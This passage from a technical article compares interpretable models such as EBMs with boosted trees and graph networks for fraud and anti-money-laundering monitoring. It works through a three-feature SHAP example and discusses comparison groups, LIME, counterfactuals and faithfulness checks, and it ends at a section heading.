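Log-odds of −2.5 correspond to a probability of 7.6%, up from 0.25% at the starting value. If the bank's threshold is 5%, the model generates an alert for her. An analyst can see that there would be no alert without the deposits just under €10,000, because they add 1.9 to the log-odds and the probability would otherwise be 1.2%. These figures are the model's calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could misreport it.

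Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) also have limits. The EBM tuned for card fraud in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) had 30 features and 20 feature pairs, so a full explanation of one score lists 50 contributions. EBMs usually leave out effects that depend on three or more features together. And if two features measure nearly the same thing, such as cash over 14 days and over 30 days, the model may divide their contribution between them, making each look minor.

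### Models that need a separate explanation

Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of accounts that criminals use to move money, calls it the dominant approach in deployed anti-money-laundering systems. The card-fraud model that Mestre and colleagues describe uses XGBoost, a common implementation, with 250 trees up to six levels deep. Each score is the sum of the results of 250 paths, which together can contain as many as 1,500 conditions. Anyone with access to the model can inspect these conditions, but they don't give an analyst a usable reason for the score. Banks therefore usually summarise the score with SHAP.

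A bank can make boosted trees somewhat more predictable by requiring that a higher value of a given feature never lowers the score. If the bank applies this rule to cash, for example, more cash can never make a customer look safer, other things being equal. The rule prevents some strange reasons for an alert but does not make the whole model readable.

Neural networks pass features through layers of weighted sums, and the individual weights mean little to an analyst. Graph neural networks treat accounts as points and payments as links, and combine each account's data with its neighbours' data. An alert may therefore stem from accounts two or three payments away. That can be what an investigator needs, but the bank could hardly explain the alert to a customer without revealing other people's transactions. A graph network also works best with a complete record of who paid whom, and a single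 bank has only part of it.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match such a model completely, since an explanation that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

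She also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She wrote that when data consist of meaningful features in a table, the differences between methods are often small once developers have prepared the data well. Many models tend to fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her main example was a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

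Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

An imperfect separate explanation may be good enough if the bank knows how imperfect it is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measures this by turning an explanation into predictions and comparing them with the model's own on new data. The best explanation method varied with the data, so a bank would have to run this check on its own model.

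Another objection is that simple types of model are not always readable in practice. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a very deep tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. This is a good reason to limit the number of features, but it gives little support for using 250 trees instead.

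Rudin's weaker proposal seems hard to oppose. Training an explainable boosting machine (EBM) alongside a boosted model takes little work compared with building a monitoring system, and unless a bank compares the two models, it cannot know what it gains from the more complex one.

### What finance professionals say they need

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, argue that framing the choice as accuracy against explainability is too narrow. Between April and November 2025 they asked 20 finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt a system, while cost and speed limited what was practical. The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion, not as statistical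 evidence.

One interviewee showed SHAP plots to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team did not understand the plots, so he translated them into descriptions by hand. This supports Rudin's view that a separate explanation adds a step that can go wrong, though the team's familiarity with coefficients may have mattered as much as their simplicity.

Two interviewees said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. This is their account rather than a rule, and it does not fit transaction monitoring well. According to the Dutch Banking Association, the Dutch central bank's guidance says that AI and models help firms detect suspicious patterns and complex transactions.

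### How large is the accuracy gap?

Several recent comparisons can be used to test these claims. Fazel and colleagues used a well-known set of 284,807 real European card payments. Mishra (2026), in *ERP-RiskBench*, used a multinational company's purchasing records, which are real but not bank payments. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) used PaySim, a simulator of mobile-money payments. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, used HI-Small, a synthetic IBM dataset of about five million transfers.

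| Dataset | Interpretable models | Complex models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments (real) | Logistic regression 0.981; short tree 0.926; EBM 0.984 | XGBoost 0.980 | ROC-AUC |
| Purchasing records (real) | Logistic regression 0.389; EBM 0.601 | XGBoost 0.598; combination of four tree models 0.629 | AUPRC |
| PaySim (synthetic) | Logistic regression 0.390 | XGBoost 0.537 | F1 |
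| HI-Small (synthetic) | None tested | XGBoost 0.385; best graph network 0.649 | AUPRC |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random fraudulent payment above a random honest one. It can be very high when fraud is rare, even if most alerts are false. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across levels of recall and is more informative for rare events. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. The three measures are not comparable, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

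An EBM and XGBoost rank payments in the card data almost equally well. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite a separate benchmark in which both scored 0.981. The models differ more in which payments they flag. In a test by Fazel and colleagues, XGBoost found 82% of frauds with a precision of 81%, while the EBM found 76% with a precision of 92%. At those rates, XGBoost would catch about 29 more of the dataset's 492 frauds but produce about 63 more false alerts. A different threshold could reverse the difference, so this does not show that either model is better. The test also used 18 features that the EBM had selected, which may have favoured it.

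The type of interpretable model mattered in Mishra's results. Logistic regression did much worse than XGBoost, but the EBM matched XGBoost. The labels came from compliance rules, such as whether an invoice agreed with the order, and an EBM is well suited to recovering clear thresholds of this kind. How Mishra divided the data affected scores more than the choice between good models. The best model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and labels, was 0.028 higher than the EBM's, while splitting the data at random, instead of by date and supplier, inflated scores by 0.08 to 0.12. A bank that tests on randomly chosen past payments could therefore see a much larger improvement in testing than in use.

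The PaySim comparison did not include an additive model, so it only shows that XGBoost beat logistic regression. LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, scored 0.435, not far above logistic regression's 0.390.

The largest gap is in laundering networks. The best graph network on HI-Small scored 0.649, but two simpler ones scored 0.257 and 0.342, below XGBoost. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) also uses XGBoost as a baseline that is expected to have limited performance. It gives XGBoost a flat table of features, while the graph networks use the links between accounts. In both studies, XGBoost had no direct information about the wider network. The gap on HI-Small may therefore be due more to the information each model had than to its interpretability.

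A fairer test would give an EBM features that describe the network, such as how many accounts sent money to a customer and how quickly it moved on. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) partly does this with a readable score for smurfing, in which launderers split money into small amounts and route it through several accounts. In one test on synthetic data, only 1.6% of the 1,000 highest-ranked results were laundering when the score was used alone, compared with 16.3% when a decision tree was added. Both figures were far lower under stricter cut-offs.

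Synthetic data limit these conclusions considerably. HI-Small contains simulated laundering in the form of cycles, fans and similar patterns, which graph networks are designed to find. Its labels are also complete, whereas a real bank's labels mostly record which customers its analysts found suspicious. A graph network that does well on HI-Small can find the simulator's patterns, but real launderers may behave differently. The evidence so far supports Rudin's argument well for individual card payments, but the argument remains largely untested for laundering networks.

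### One general model or several small ones

A bank also has to choose between one general model and a set of focus models, one per typology. The Dutch Banking Association suggests that a general model can serve as a base with focus models alongside it, but does not recommend either approach for every case.

If the focus model for split deposits gives the shop owner a high score and the one for high-risk countries gives a low score, the analyst knows what to investigate. With a general model, the bank has to work this out afterwards by assigning each feature to a typology and adding up the contributions for each typology. The assignment becomes arbitrary when a feature belongs to several typologies. Large cash deposits, for instance, could point to drug sales or undeclared income.

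The separation also helps with maintenance, because the bank can rebuild a poorly performing focus model without changing the reasons produced by the others. Some focus models can be simple scoring rules, while others use machine learning. However, a bank with many typologies will have many models to maintain, and rare typologies may have too few past cases to train a model.

To catch risks that interact, a bank may add another model that combines the focus models' scores. If that model is a large set of boosted trees, some of the benefit is lost, because the analyst again needs a separate explanation of how the typologies led to the alert. An additive model would keep each typology's share visible, and could include terms for a few pairs of typologies known to occur together. The analyst also needs more than a focus model's name and score, because "Split deposits: 0.94" shows where to look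 but not which deposits caused the score.

### Time, drift and features without names

Mestre and colleagues describe a representative card-fraud system, rather than one bank's actual deployment, that has to fit any explanation into its 200-millisecond limit. Typical times are less than 50 milliseconds for SHAP, about 60 for finding similar past cases, about 80 for LIME (which fits a simple model around one case), and about 100 for a counterfactual (the smallest change that would have reversed the decision). Extracting readable rules from the whole model is only feasible offline.

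Mestre and colleagues rate these methods for compliance staff, users and developers in a framework they call the Explainability Solution Space. They recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for blocked payments that go to review or dispute, and a weekly set of extracted rules for audits. The ratings are based on published research and expert judgement, without tests on analysts or customers, so they are more useful as a checklist than as proof that one method works best.

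A bank may also not need to explain every payment. At the stated precision and recall, the system would produce about 3,900 alerts a day from 4.2 million payments. At 50 milliseconds each, explaining every payment would take about 58 hours of computing time per day, while explaining only the alerts would take just over three minutes. The bank can explain the alerts after the decision if it keeps the feature values and the exact version of the model. An EBM needs little extra computation for explanations because it calculates the contributions as part of the score. Time is also less of a problem in anti-money-laundering work. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees said that financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear their cases.

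Drift is the loss of accuracy when behaviour changes, and fraudsters cause it deliberately by adapting to controls. Retraining can restore accuracy, but it may also change the reasons given for an alert, so the same deposits could produce a different explanation a month later. With an EBM, staff can compare the old and new curves before approving the update. EBMs cannot learn continuously from new cases, as Fazel and colleagues note, so banks must retrain them in batches. Training on the card data took Liyanage and Thayasivam about eight minutes, but a large bank would have far more data.

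Interpretable models are of little use if nobody understands their inputs. The publishers of the European card data protected customers' privacy by turning 28 of the 30 features into mathematical mixtures of the originals, named V1 to V28. For one fraud that Fazel and colleagues examined, their EBM gave a probability of 92.7%, and the largest contribution came from V14, with a value of −3.46. The calculation is completely transparent, but an analyst could not use it. Results on this dataset therefore show that EBMs can be accurate on card fraud, but not that they produce useful reasons.

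Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, measured how much readable inputs reduce fraud-detection performance on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 transactions. Fields such as card identifiers and email domains have too many values for a simple list. A neural network can learn a string of numbers to represent each value, or the values can be sorted by past fraud rate into five tiers that an auditor can read. With the same boosted-tree model, the learned numbers reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.793 and the tiers 0.770. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method with its own way of handling such fields, reached 0.822. The researchers split the data at random rather than by date, so results in use could differ.

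An input that analysts easily understand can still be a poor reason for blocking a payment. In the same data, payments linked to outlook.com addresses had a fraud rate of 16.5%, compared with 1.2% for Comcast addresses, but few customers would accept their email provider as grounds for a block.

### Which model to try first

The table applies if the bank trains models on older data, tests them on newer data, and compares them at the number of alerts its staff can handle.

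| Situation | Try first | Reason for the alert | Consider more complexity if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known typology with one or two clear signs | A rule | The condition that the customer met | The rule misses too many cases or flags too many ordinary customers |
| Known typology with several signs | A scorecard or EBM for that typology | The typology and the largest contributions | Boosted trees find clearly more cases for the same number of alerts |
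| Card payments that need an instant decision | An EBM | The largest contributions | Boosted trees do clearly better, and the bank stores what it needs to explain alerts later |
| Several typologies that interact | Focus models, with an additive model to combine them | Each typology's share of the score | The combination still misses cases that a general model finds |
| Laundering through many linked accounts | An EBM with features that describe the network | The network features that raised the score | A graph network does much better on the bank's own data, and analysts can see which links mattered |
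| Important inputs that nobody can put into words | Readable replacements for those inputs | Depends on the model | The loss of accuracy is large, and people will check the facts before the bank acts against a customer |

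## Computing a SHAP explanation for one alert

SHAP explains a customer's score by dividing the difference between that score and a reference score among the features. The calculation for a real model is too long to follow by hand, but three features are enough to show how it works.

### Dividing one score among three features

Suppose a man opens an account, pays in a large amount of cash within a month, and sends money to a payee abroad whom he has never paid before. An invented model has three yes-or-no features: cash deposits (A), a new account (B) and a transfer to a new foreign payee (C). It gives these scores:

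| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 1.8% |
| A | −3 | 4.7% |
| B | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| C | −3 | 4.7% |
| A and B | −2 | 12% |
| A and C | −1 | 27% |
| B and C | −2 | 12% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 73% |

The man has all three features, so he scores 1, while a customer with none of them scores −4. SHAP has to account for the 5-point difference.

One approach would be to add the features one at a time and note how far each raises the score. However, the result depends on the order. Cash deposits add 1 point if they come first and 3 points if they come last. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how players who cooperate in a game should share the winnings. His solution was to average over every possible order. Three features have six:

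| Order | Cash deposits (A) | New account (B) | Foreign transfer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.92 | 1.17 | 1.92 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and apart from rounding they add up to 5. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

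φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The second is the amount that feature *i* adds to the score when it joins the set. For cash deposits, the formula gives ⅓ × 1 + ⅙ × 1.5 + ⅙ × 2 + ⅓ × 3 = 1.92.

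Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, set out Shapley's result that no other formula has all four of these properties:

- The contributions add up to the whole difference in score.
- Two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same contribution, as cash deposits and the foreign transfer do here.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
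- If a model's score is the sum of two smaller models' scores, each feature's contribution is also the sum of its contributions in the two.

Because of the last property, software can explain a boosted model one tree at a time and add up the results.

The contributions are in log-odds, and an analyst can't convert them into probabilities one by one. If the new account's 1.17 is added first, it raises the probability from 1.8% to 5.6%, or about 4 percentage points. If it is added last, it raises the probability from 46% to 73%, or about 27 points. The bank could calculate Shapley values for the probabilities instead, but these would be different numbers, so it should state the unit in each explanation.

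### Removing one feature

An analyst may have a simpler question, such as what the score would have been without the cash deposits. The first table already shows that the probability would fall from 73% to 12%. It would also fall to 12% without the foreign transfer, but only to 27% if the account were not new.

Each of these results is a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done with different inputs. If the bank's threshold is 20%, removing either the cash or the transfer would have prevented the alert. The new account gets 1.17 of the 5 points, but there would still have been an alert if the man had opened his account years ago.

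In log-odds, removing the cash lowers the score by 3 points, removing the transfer lowers it by 3, and making the account older lowers it by 2. These effects can't be read as shares of the score, because they add up to 8 points and there are only 5 to explain. The total is too high because each effect includes the contribution of the same combination of features.

For a feature with many possible values, software can plot how one customer's score changes as that feature varies and everything else stays fixed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering*, a white paper from the software vendor SAS, gives an example with a flag for politically exposed persons, who hold prominent public positions. For one transaction, the flag raised the predicted probability from about 0.6 to 0.8. The average increase across the data was larger, from about 0.3 to 0.8, so it would have overstated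 the flag's effect on that transaction.

### Features that reinforce each other

The contributions are listed as 1.92 each for the cash deposits and the foreign transfer, as if they were separate reasons. But each adds only 1 point on its own, while the two together add 3. An analyst who reads the list may look into the cash and the transfer separately, when the suspicious part is that money arrived as cash and then left the country.

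SHAP interaction values, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced, make this visible. They form a table with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the effects of pairs elsewhere, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes. For this alert, the table is:

| | Cash deposits | New account | Foreign transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | 0.917 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
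| New account | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Foreign transfer | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.917 |

Each row adds up to that feature's SHAP value. The method splits each pair's effect equally between its two features, so the cash and the transfer together account for 1.25 points. All the pairs account for 2.75 of the 5 points, more than the three features account for separately. (The cash deposits' own effect is slightly below 1 because the table has no separate place for the effect of all three features together.)

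The card-fraud system that Mestre and colleagues describe has 87 features and therefore 3,741 pairs of features, so a bank could show an analyst only the largest interactions. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) gives an efficient way to calculate interactions among any number of features in tree models. It leaves for later research whether seeing these interactions helps people understand a model better.

A bank can also treat the cash and the transfer as one feature, "cash in, then money abroad". The Shapley calculation then gives 3.75 points to this feature and 1.25 to the new account. This grouping matches how an investigator would describe the case, but it shows that the contributions depend on how the bank defines its features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows a similar effect in census data, where sorting ages into bands changed the explanation for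 the same person. Replacing account age in days with "new" or "not new" would probably change a bank's explanations too.

### Choosing whom to compare the customer with

So far, the comparison has been with an established customer who had neither cash deposits nor a new foreign payee. The bank could just as well compare the man with other new customers. Their scores start at −3.5 rather than −4, and since they all have new accounts, having one can't explain why he scored higher. A comparison with established customers who also deposit a lot of cash gives a third set of contributions.

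| Comparison group | Starting score | Cash deposits | New account | Foreign transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established customers with none of the features | −4 | 1.92 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| New accounts only | −3.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Established customers with cash deposits | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The model and the man's score are the same in every row, and every row is correct. Depending on the group, cash is either one of the two main reasons for the alert or not a reason.

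*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) therefore argues that people who use Shapley values should choose the comparison deliberately rather than leave it to the software. It draws on psychological research showing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. It also proves that when a customer is compared with a mixed group, each contribution is the average of those found by comparing the customer with each member separately. If half the comparison customers had new accounts and were otherwise like those in the first row, the new account's contribution would be about 0.58.

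Merrick and Taly tested the effect of the comparison group on a model of loan defaults, using a high-income borrower whom the model had rejected with a score of 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, income and the debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the comparison included only accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts remained the main reason in both cases. Rejected applicants presumably want to know how they differ from people who got a loan, so the second comparison suits them better.

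An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed very little on average to one prediction, yet it was the most important feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others.

*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as negligible when the two have similar distributions. This is reasonable for two large samples of the same customers, but new accounts by definition differ from the customer base as a whole.

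A poor choice of comparison group can also hide a legally important reason for an alert. Suppose the model gave some nationalities higher scores. If the bank compared a customer only with people of the same nationality, nationality would contribute zero, and the explanation would not show that the model had used it. A bank should therefore choose its comparison groups before seeing individual results, and name the group in the explanation, for example "compared with other accounts less than three months old". Established customers in the same line of business seem a sensible default for laundering alerts, because analysts already ask whether behaviour is normal for that kind of business.

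### From three features to a real model

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Others had already used Shapley values to explain models. Lundberg and Lee showed that several existing explanation methods produced a list of feature contributions that are added together, and they proved that only Shapley values give such a list three properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, and features missing from the input contribute nothing. The third property, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, that feature's contribution does not fall.

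To calculate these values for a real model, software has to solve two problems. The first is that most models can't produce a score when features are missing. SHAP therefore fills the gaps with values from a set of other customers, called the background data, runs the model on each completed record and averages the scores. These customers are the comparison group, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

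The other problem is the number of combinations. Three features have eight, 20 have about a million, and the 87 in the card-fraud system have about 1.5 × 10²⁶. One solution is to sample orders at random, but halving the error takes four times as many orders. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, instead samples combinations of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's scores. With suitable weights, the regression coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP works for any type of model and usually needs fewer model runs than sampling orders does.

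SHAP values estimated from a small sample of comparison cases can be unreliable. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle rental example, the hour of the day had an estimated contribution of −10 rentals when they used 100 comparison cases. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so the direction of the effect was unknown. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also notes that repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations for the same case and model. A bank that uses sampling should report the interval, or at least keep the sample and the random seed so that it can reproduce the result.

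Banks that use boosted trees don't need to sample orders or combinations of features. TreeSHAP, from the 2018 paper that introduced interaction values, calculates the contributions exactly from the structure of the trees, given its chosen treatment of missing features. The work of calculating them directly is proportional to *TL*2ᴹ, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of end points in a tree, and *M* the number of features. TreeSHAP reduces this to *TLD*², where *D* is the maximum depth. For 250 trees with up to 64 end points, six levels and 87 features, *TL*2ᴹ is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, whereas *TLD*² is 576,000. This reduction is why a bank can explain a card payment in milliseconds, although the figures themselves are not running times.

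In an additive model, such as a scorecard or an explainable boosting machine without feature pairs, each feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added. Its Shapley value is therefore its term in the model minus the average of that term in the comparison group.

### Features that move together

When the software leaves out a feature, it substitutes other plausible values for it. Interventional SHAP takes these values from the comparison group regardless of the customer's other features, while conditional SHAP takes them only from customers who match on the features still present. The two methods give the same result when features are independent, but many features in banking data are correlated, such as cash deposited over 14 days and over 30 days.

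*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how interventional and conditional SHAP differ. A model has two yes-or-no features that are always equal, and its score is the value of the first. Half of all cases have the value 1, so the average score is 0.5. A case with a score of 1 is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the features. Interventional SHAP gives all of it to the first feature. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, even though the model ignores the second feature, because knowing the second reveals the first.

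Conditional SHAP can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagined a removal company whose hiring model recommends every man and no women. 90% of the applicants are men, and everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between his sex and his lifting, at 0.05 each. Interventional SHAP gives 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting, because the model uses only sex.

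The argument for conditional SHAP is that the interventional version runs the model on customers who could not exist. It might combine an account opened last week with ten years of payment history, and a model's score for such a record may mean little. Sarpong and Commey note that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version in risk management for this reason. Janzing and colleagues replied, in effect, that the aim is to explain what the model does with its inputs, not how those inputs are related in the world. They pointed out that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by assuming independent features, which gives the interventional version. They argued that the interventional version should have been the definition.

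For a monitoring alert, interventional SHAP seems the better default, because the bank first needs to know which inputs its model used. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it for tree models on tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version when features are structurally linked. Adding up the contributions of near-duplicate features may also help, so that an analyst sees a single entry for "cash".

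TreeSHAP has an interventional version, which uses background data, and a path-dependent version, which needs none because it uses the share of training cases that went down each branch of a tree. The path-dependent version is meant to approximate conditional SHAP, but *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces errors in it to an implicit assumption that the feature at each branch is independent of the rest. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), a setting called "feature_perturbation" selects the version, and the interventional one was the default at the time. Two banks with identical models could therefore give different reasons for the same alert if they chose different settings.

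Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. For an alert, the most important items to store are the model version, the unit of the score, the comparison group, the treatment of missing features and the sample size. The contributions will add up correctly whichever of these choices the bank makes, so a correct sum doesn't show that it chose well. Reliability also varies with the type of model. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) found SHAP explanations far more stable for XGBoost than for one kind of neural network.

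### LIME and counterfactual searches

LIME, an older alternative to SHAP, also produces a list of contributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. The software varies the customer's data, scores each variation with the complex model, and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then usually fits a linear model, whose coefficients are the explanation.

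LIME's result depends on how large the neighbourhood is. If LIME gave equal weight to all eight combinations in the worked alert, with no penalty for complexity, the coefficients would be 1.88 for the cash, 1.13 for the new account and 1.88 for the transfer, and the linear model would predict a score of 0.25 for the man instead of 1. If LIME used only his own record and the three records that differ from it in one feature, the coefficients would be 3, 2 and 3. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and showed that these choices do not generally recover the Shapley values. LIME can still be useful for a rough check, but SHAP has the advantage that its contributions always add up to the score.

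Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the inputs that would reverse the outcome. For the worked alert, the result might be that without the transfer to a new foreign payee, the score would have been below the threshold. This is easier to understand than a list of log-odds, and the EU's Court of Justice has also considered this form of explanation. But often several equally small changes would reverse the outcome. Removing the cash would also have brought this score below the threshold, so the software or the bank has to choose which change to show.

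It may also be impossible to change one feature without changing another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises counterfactual methods for ignoring this. If the man had not deposited the cash, he might have had no money to send abroad. Removing only the cash deposit gives a probability of 12%, but removing the transfer as well gives 2.9%.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe what people may wrongly infer from a counterfactual. In their example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant to increase her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that a higher balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. Either assumption could be wrong, because a complex model may reject her at a higher balance or when she is older.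 They propose that the provider check the model and state the limits of its advice on a card. On one of their cards, based on old German credit data, the advice holds for any savings above 100 Deutschmarks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

### What an attribution does not show

A contribution of 1.92 means that the cash deposits raised the model's score by that amount, averaged over the possible orders of adding features and relative to the chosen comparison group. It does not show that cash causes laundering, or even that the two are related outside the bank's data. Causal Shapley values can account for one feature influencing another, such as a cash deposit that funds a transfer, but someone first has to specify which features influence which, and errors in that specification will make the contributions wrong.

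An attribution is also not evidence of guilt. If the man had sold his car for cash and sent the money to his sister abroad for her wedding, his SHAP values would be the same as if he were laundering money. This may partly explain why Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, found no significant difference in how well people judged alerts with and without SHAP.

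An attribution doesn't show a customer what to change either. The new account contributed 1.17 points, but an older account would have lowered the man's score by 2 points, from 1 to −1. Comparing SHAP values across people can also mislead an analyst about the direction of an effect. Günther and colleagues give an example from a heart disease model in which the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients. When they increased one patient's age and kept the other features the same, the predicted risk fell because the contributions of those features changed too. To find out what a different deposit or an older account would have done, a bank should run the model again with that change.

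## Checking that the explanation is true to the model

A bank should check its explanations, mainly for faithfulness, before analysts read them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. The EU rules described earlier set no pass marks, so the bank has to choose its own and justify them, preferably before it sees the results.

### Explaining the model that is running

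The explanation has to come from the same model that raised the alert. Banks can get this wrong when they convert a model to another format. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an anti-money-laundering system for instant payments, tested on simulated data. Exporting its boosted-tree model to ONNX, a common format for running models, changed the average score by less than one ten-millionth. But the alert threshold was only about 0.0004, and rounding pushed some scores across it. The export changed 774 of 303,129 decisions, all from no alert to alert, which raised the number of alerts by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. A bank that ran the exported model but used the original to explain its alerts would be explaining those 774 with scores too low to trigger them.

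Each feature also has to contain the data its name describes. Automated tests of Abolfadl's system found a fault that confused an account's roles as payer and payee, so a feature meant to describe outgoing payments contained incoming ones. SHAP would have calculated that feature's contribution correctly but reported it under the wrong name, and the same could happen with an interpretable model.

The bank can check for both problems by rerunning the live model on the stored features of past alerts and recalculating a sample of those features from the original transactions. The pass mark can be strict, because every rerun should give the same decision and every recalculated feature should match the stored value.

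### Removing the features that the explanation names

If an explanation is faithful, changing the features it ranks highest should change the score considerably. Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the top features are removed. Sufficiency measures how close the score stays to its original value when only those features remain.

In the earlier example of the man with a new account, the cash and the foreign transfer had the highest SHAP values, at 1.92 each. Removing both lowers his score by 4.5 points, from 1 to −3.5. Keeping only those two gives −1, 2 points below the full score. However, removing either of them together with the new account lowers the score by 4 points, nearly as much. The bank can therefore interpret a large fall only if it also knows how much the score changes when it removes other features.

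The sizes of the contributions can also be tested. The two SHAP values predict a fall of 3.83 points, but the actual fall is 4.5. The infidelity measure averages the square of this gap over many changes to the inputs. Even exact SHAP values have a gap here, because the features reinforce each other, so a pass mark of zero would be unreasonable.

For a real model, a bank could take several hundred alerts from all its typologies and replace the top three features in each with values from the comparison group, then repeat the test with three randomly chosen features. The explanations might pass if replacing the top three lowers the score more than the random replacement in 95% of alerts. The bank would have to justify both the 95% threshold and the choice of three features. For the latter, it could point out that its analysts see three reasons per alert.

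As with interventional SHAP, replacing features can produce customer records that could not exist, so the score may change only because the record is strange. Replacing closely related features together reduces this problem. Another method, ROAR, removes the features and retrains the model, but retraining takes a lot of computation and the test then applies to a new model instead of the one that raised the alert. Sarpong and Commey report that different faithfulness measures often rank explanation methods differently, so a bank should use more than one measure.

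Uddin and Aziz ran removal tests on the IEEE-CIS fraud data and measured the effect on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The neural network in the table is an LSTM, a type designed for sequences.

| Features kept or removed | XGBoost: result with only these | XGBoost: fall without these | LSTM: result with only these | LSTM: fall without these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.5000 | 0.1933 | 0.4949 | 0.5532 |
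| Top 10 | 0.5011 | 0.2595 | −0.0014 | 0.0672 |
| Top 15 | 0.5108 | 0.2877 | 0.6498 | 0.1333 |

Uddin and Aziz criticise the LSTM's explanations because the model performs close to chance when given only its top five features, but the same is true of XGBoost. XGBoost's explanations do better when the top features are removed, since its performance drops steadily as more are taken out. The LSTM's removal results are hard to interpret because removing five features does far more damage than removing ten, and the results involve a negative ROC-AUC, which is impossible. Keeping only five of 431 features creates very unusual inputs, so poor performance on them does not prove that the explainer chose the wrong five.

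### Repeating the explanation

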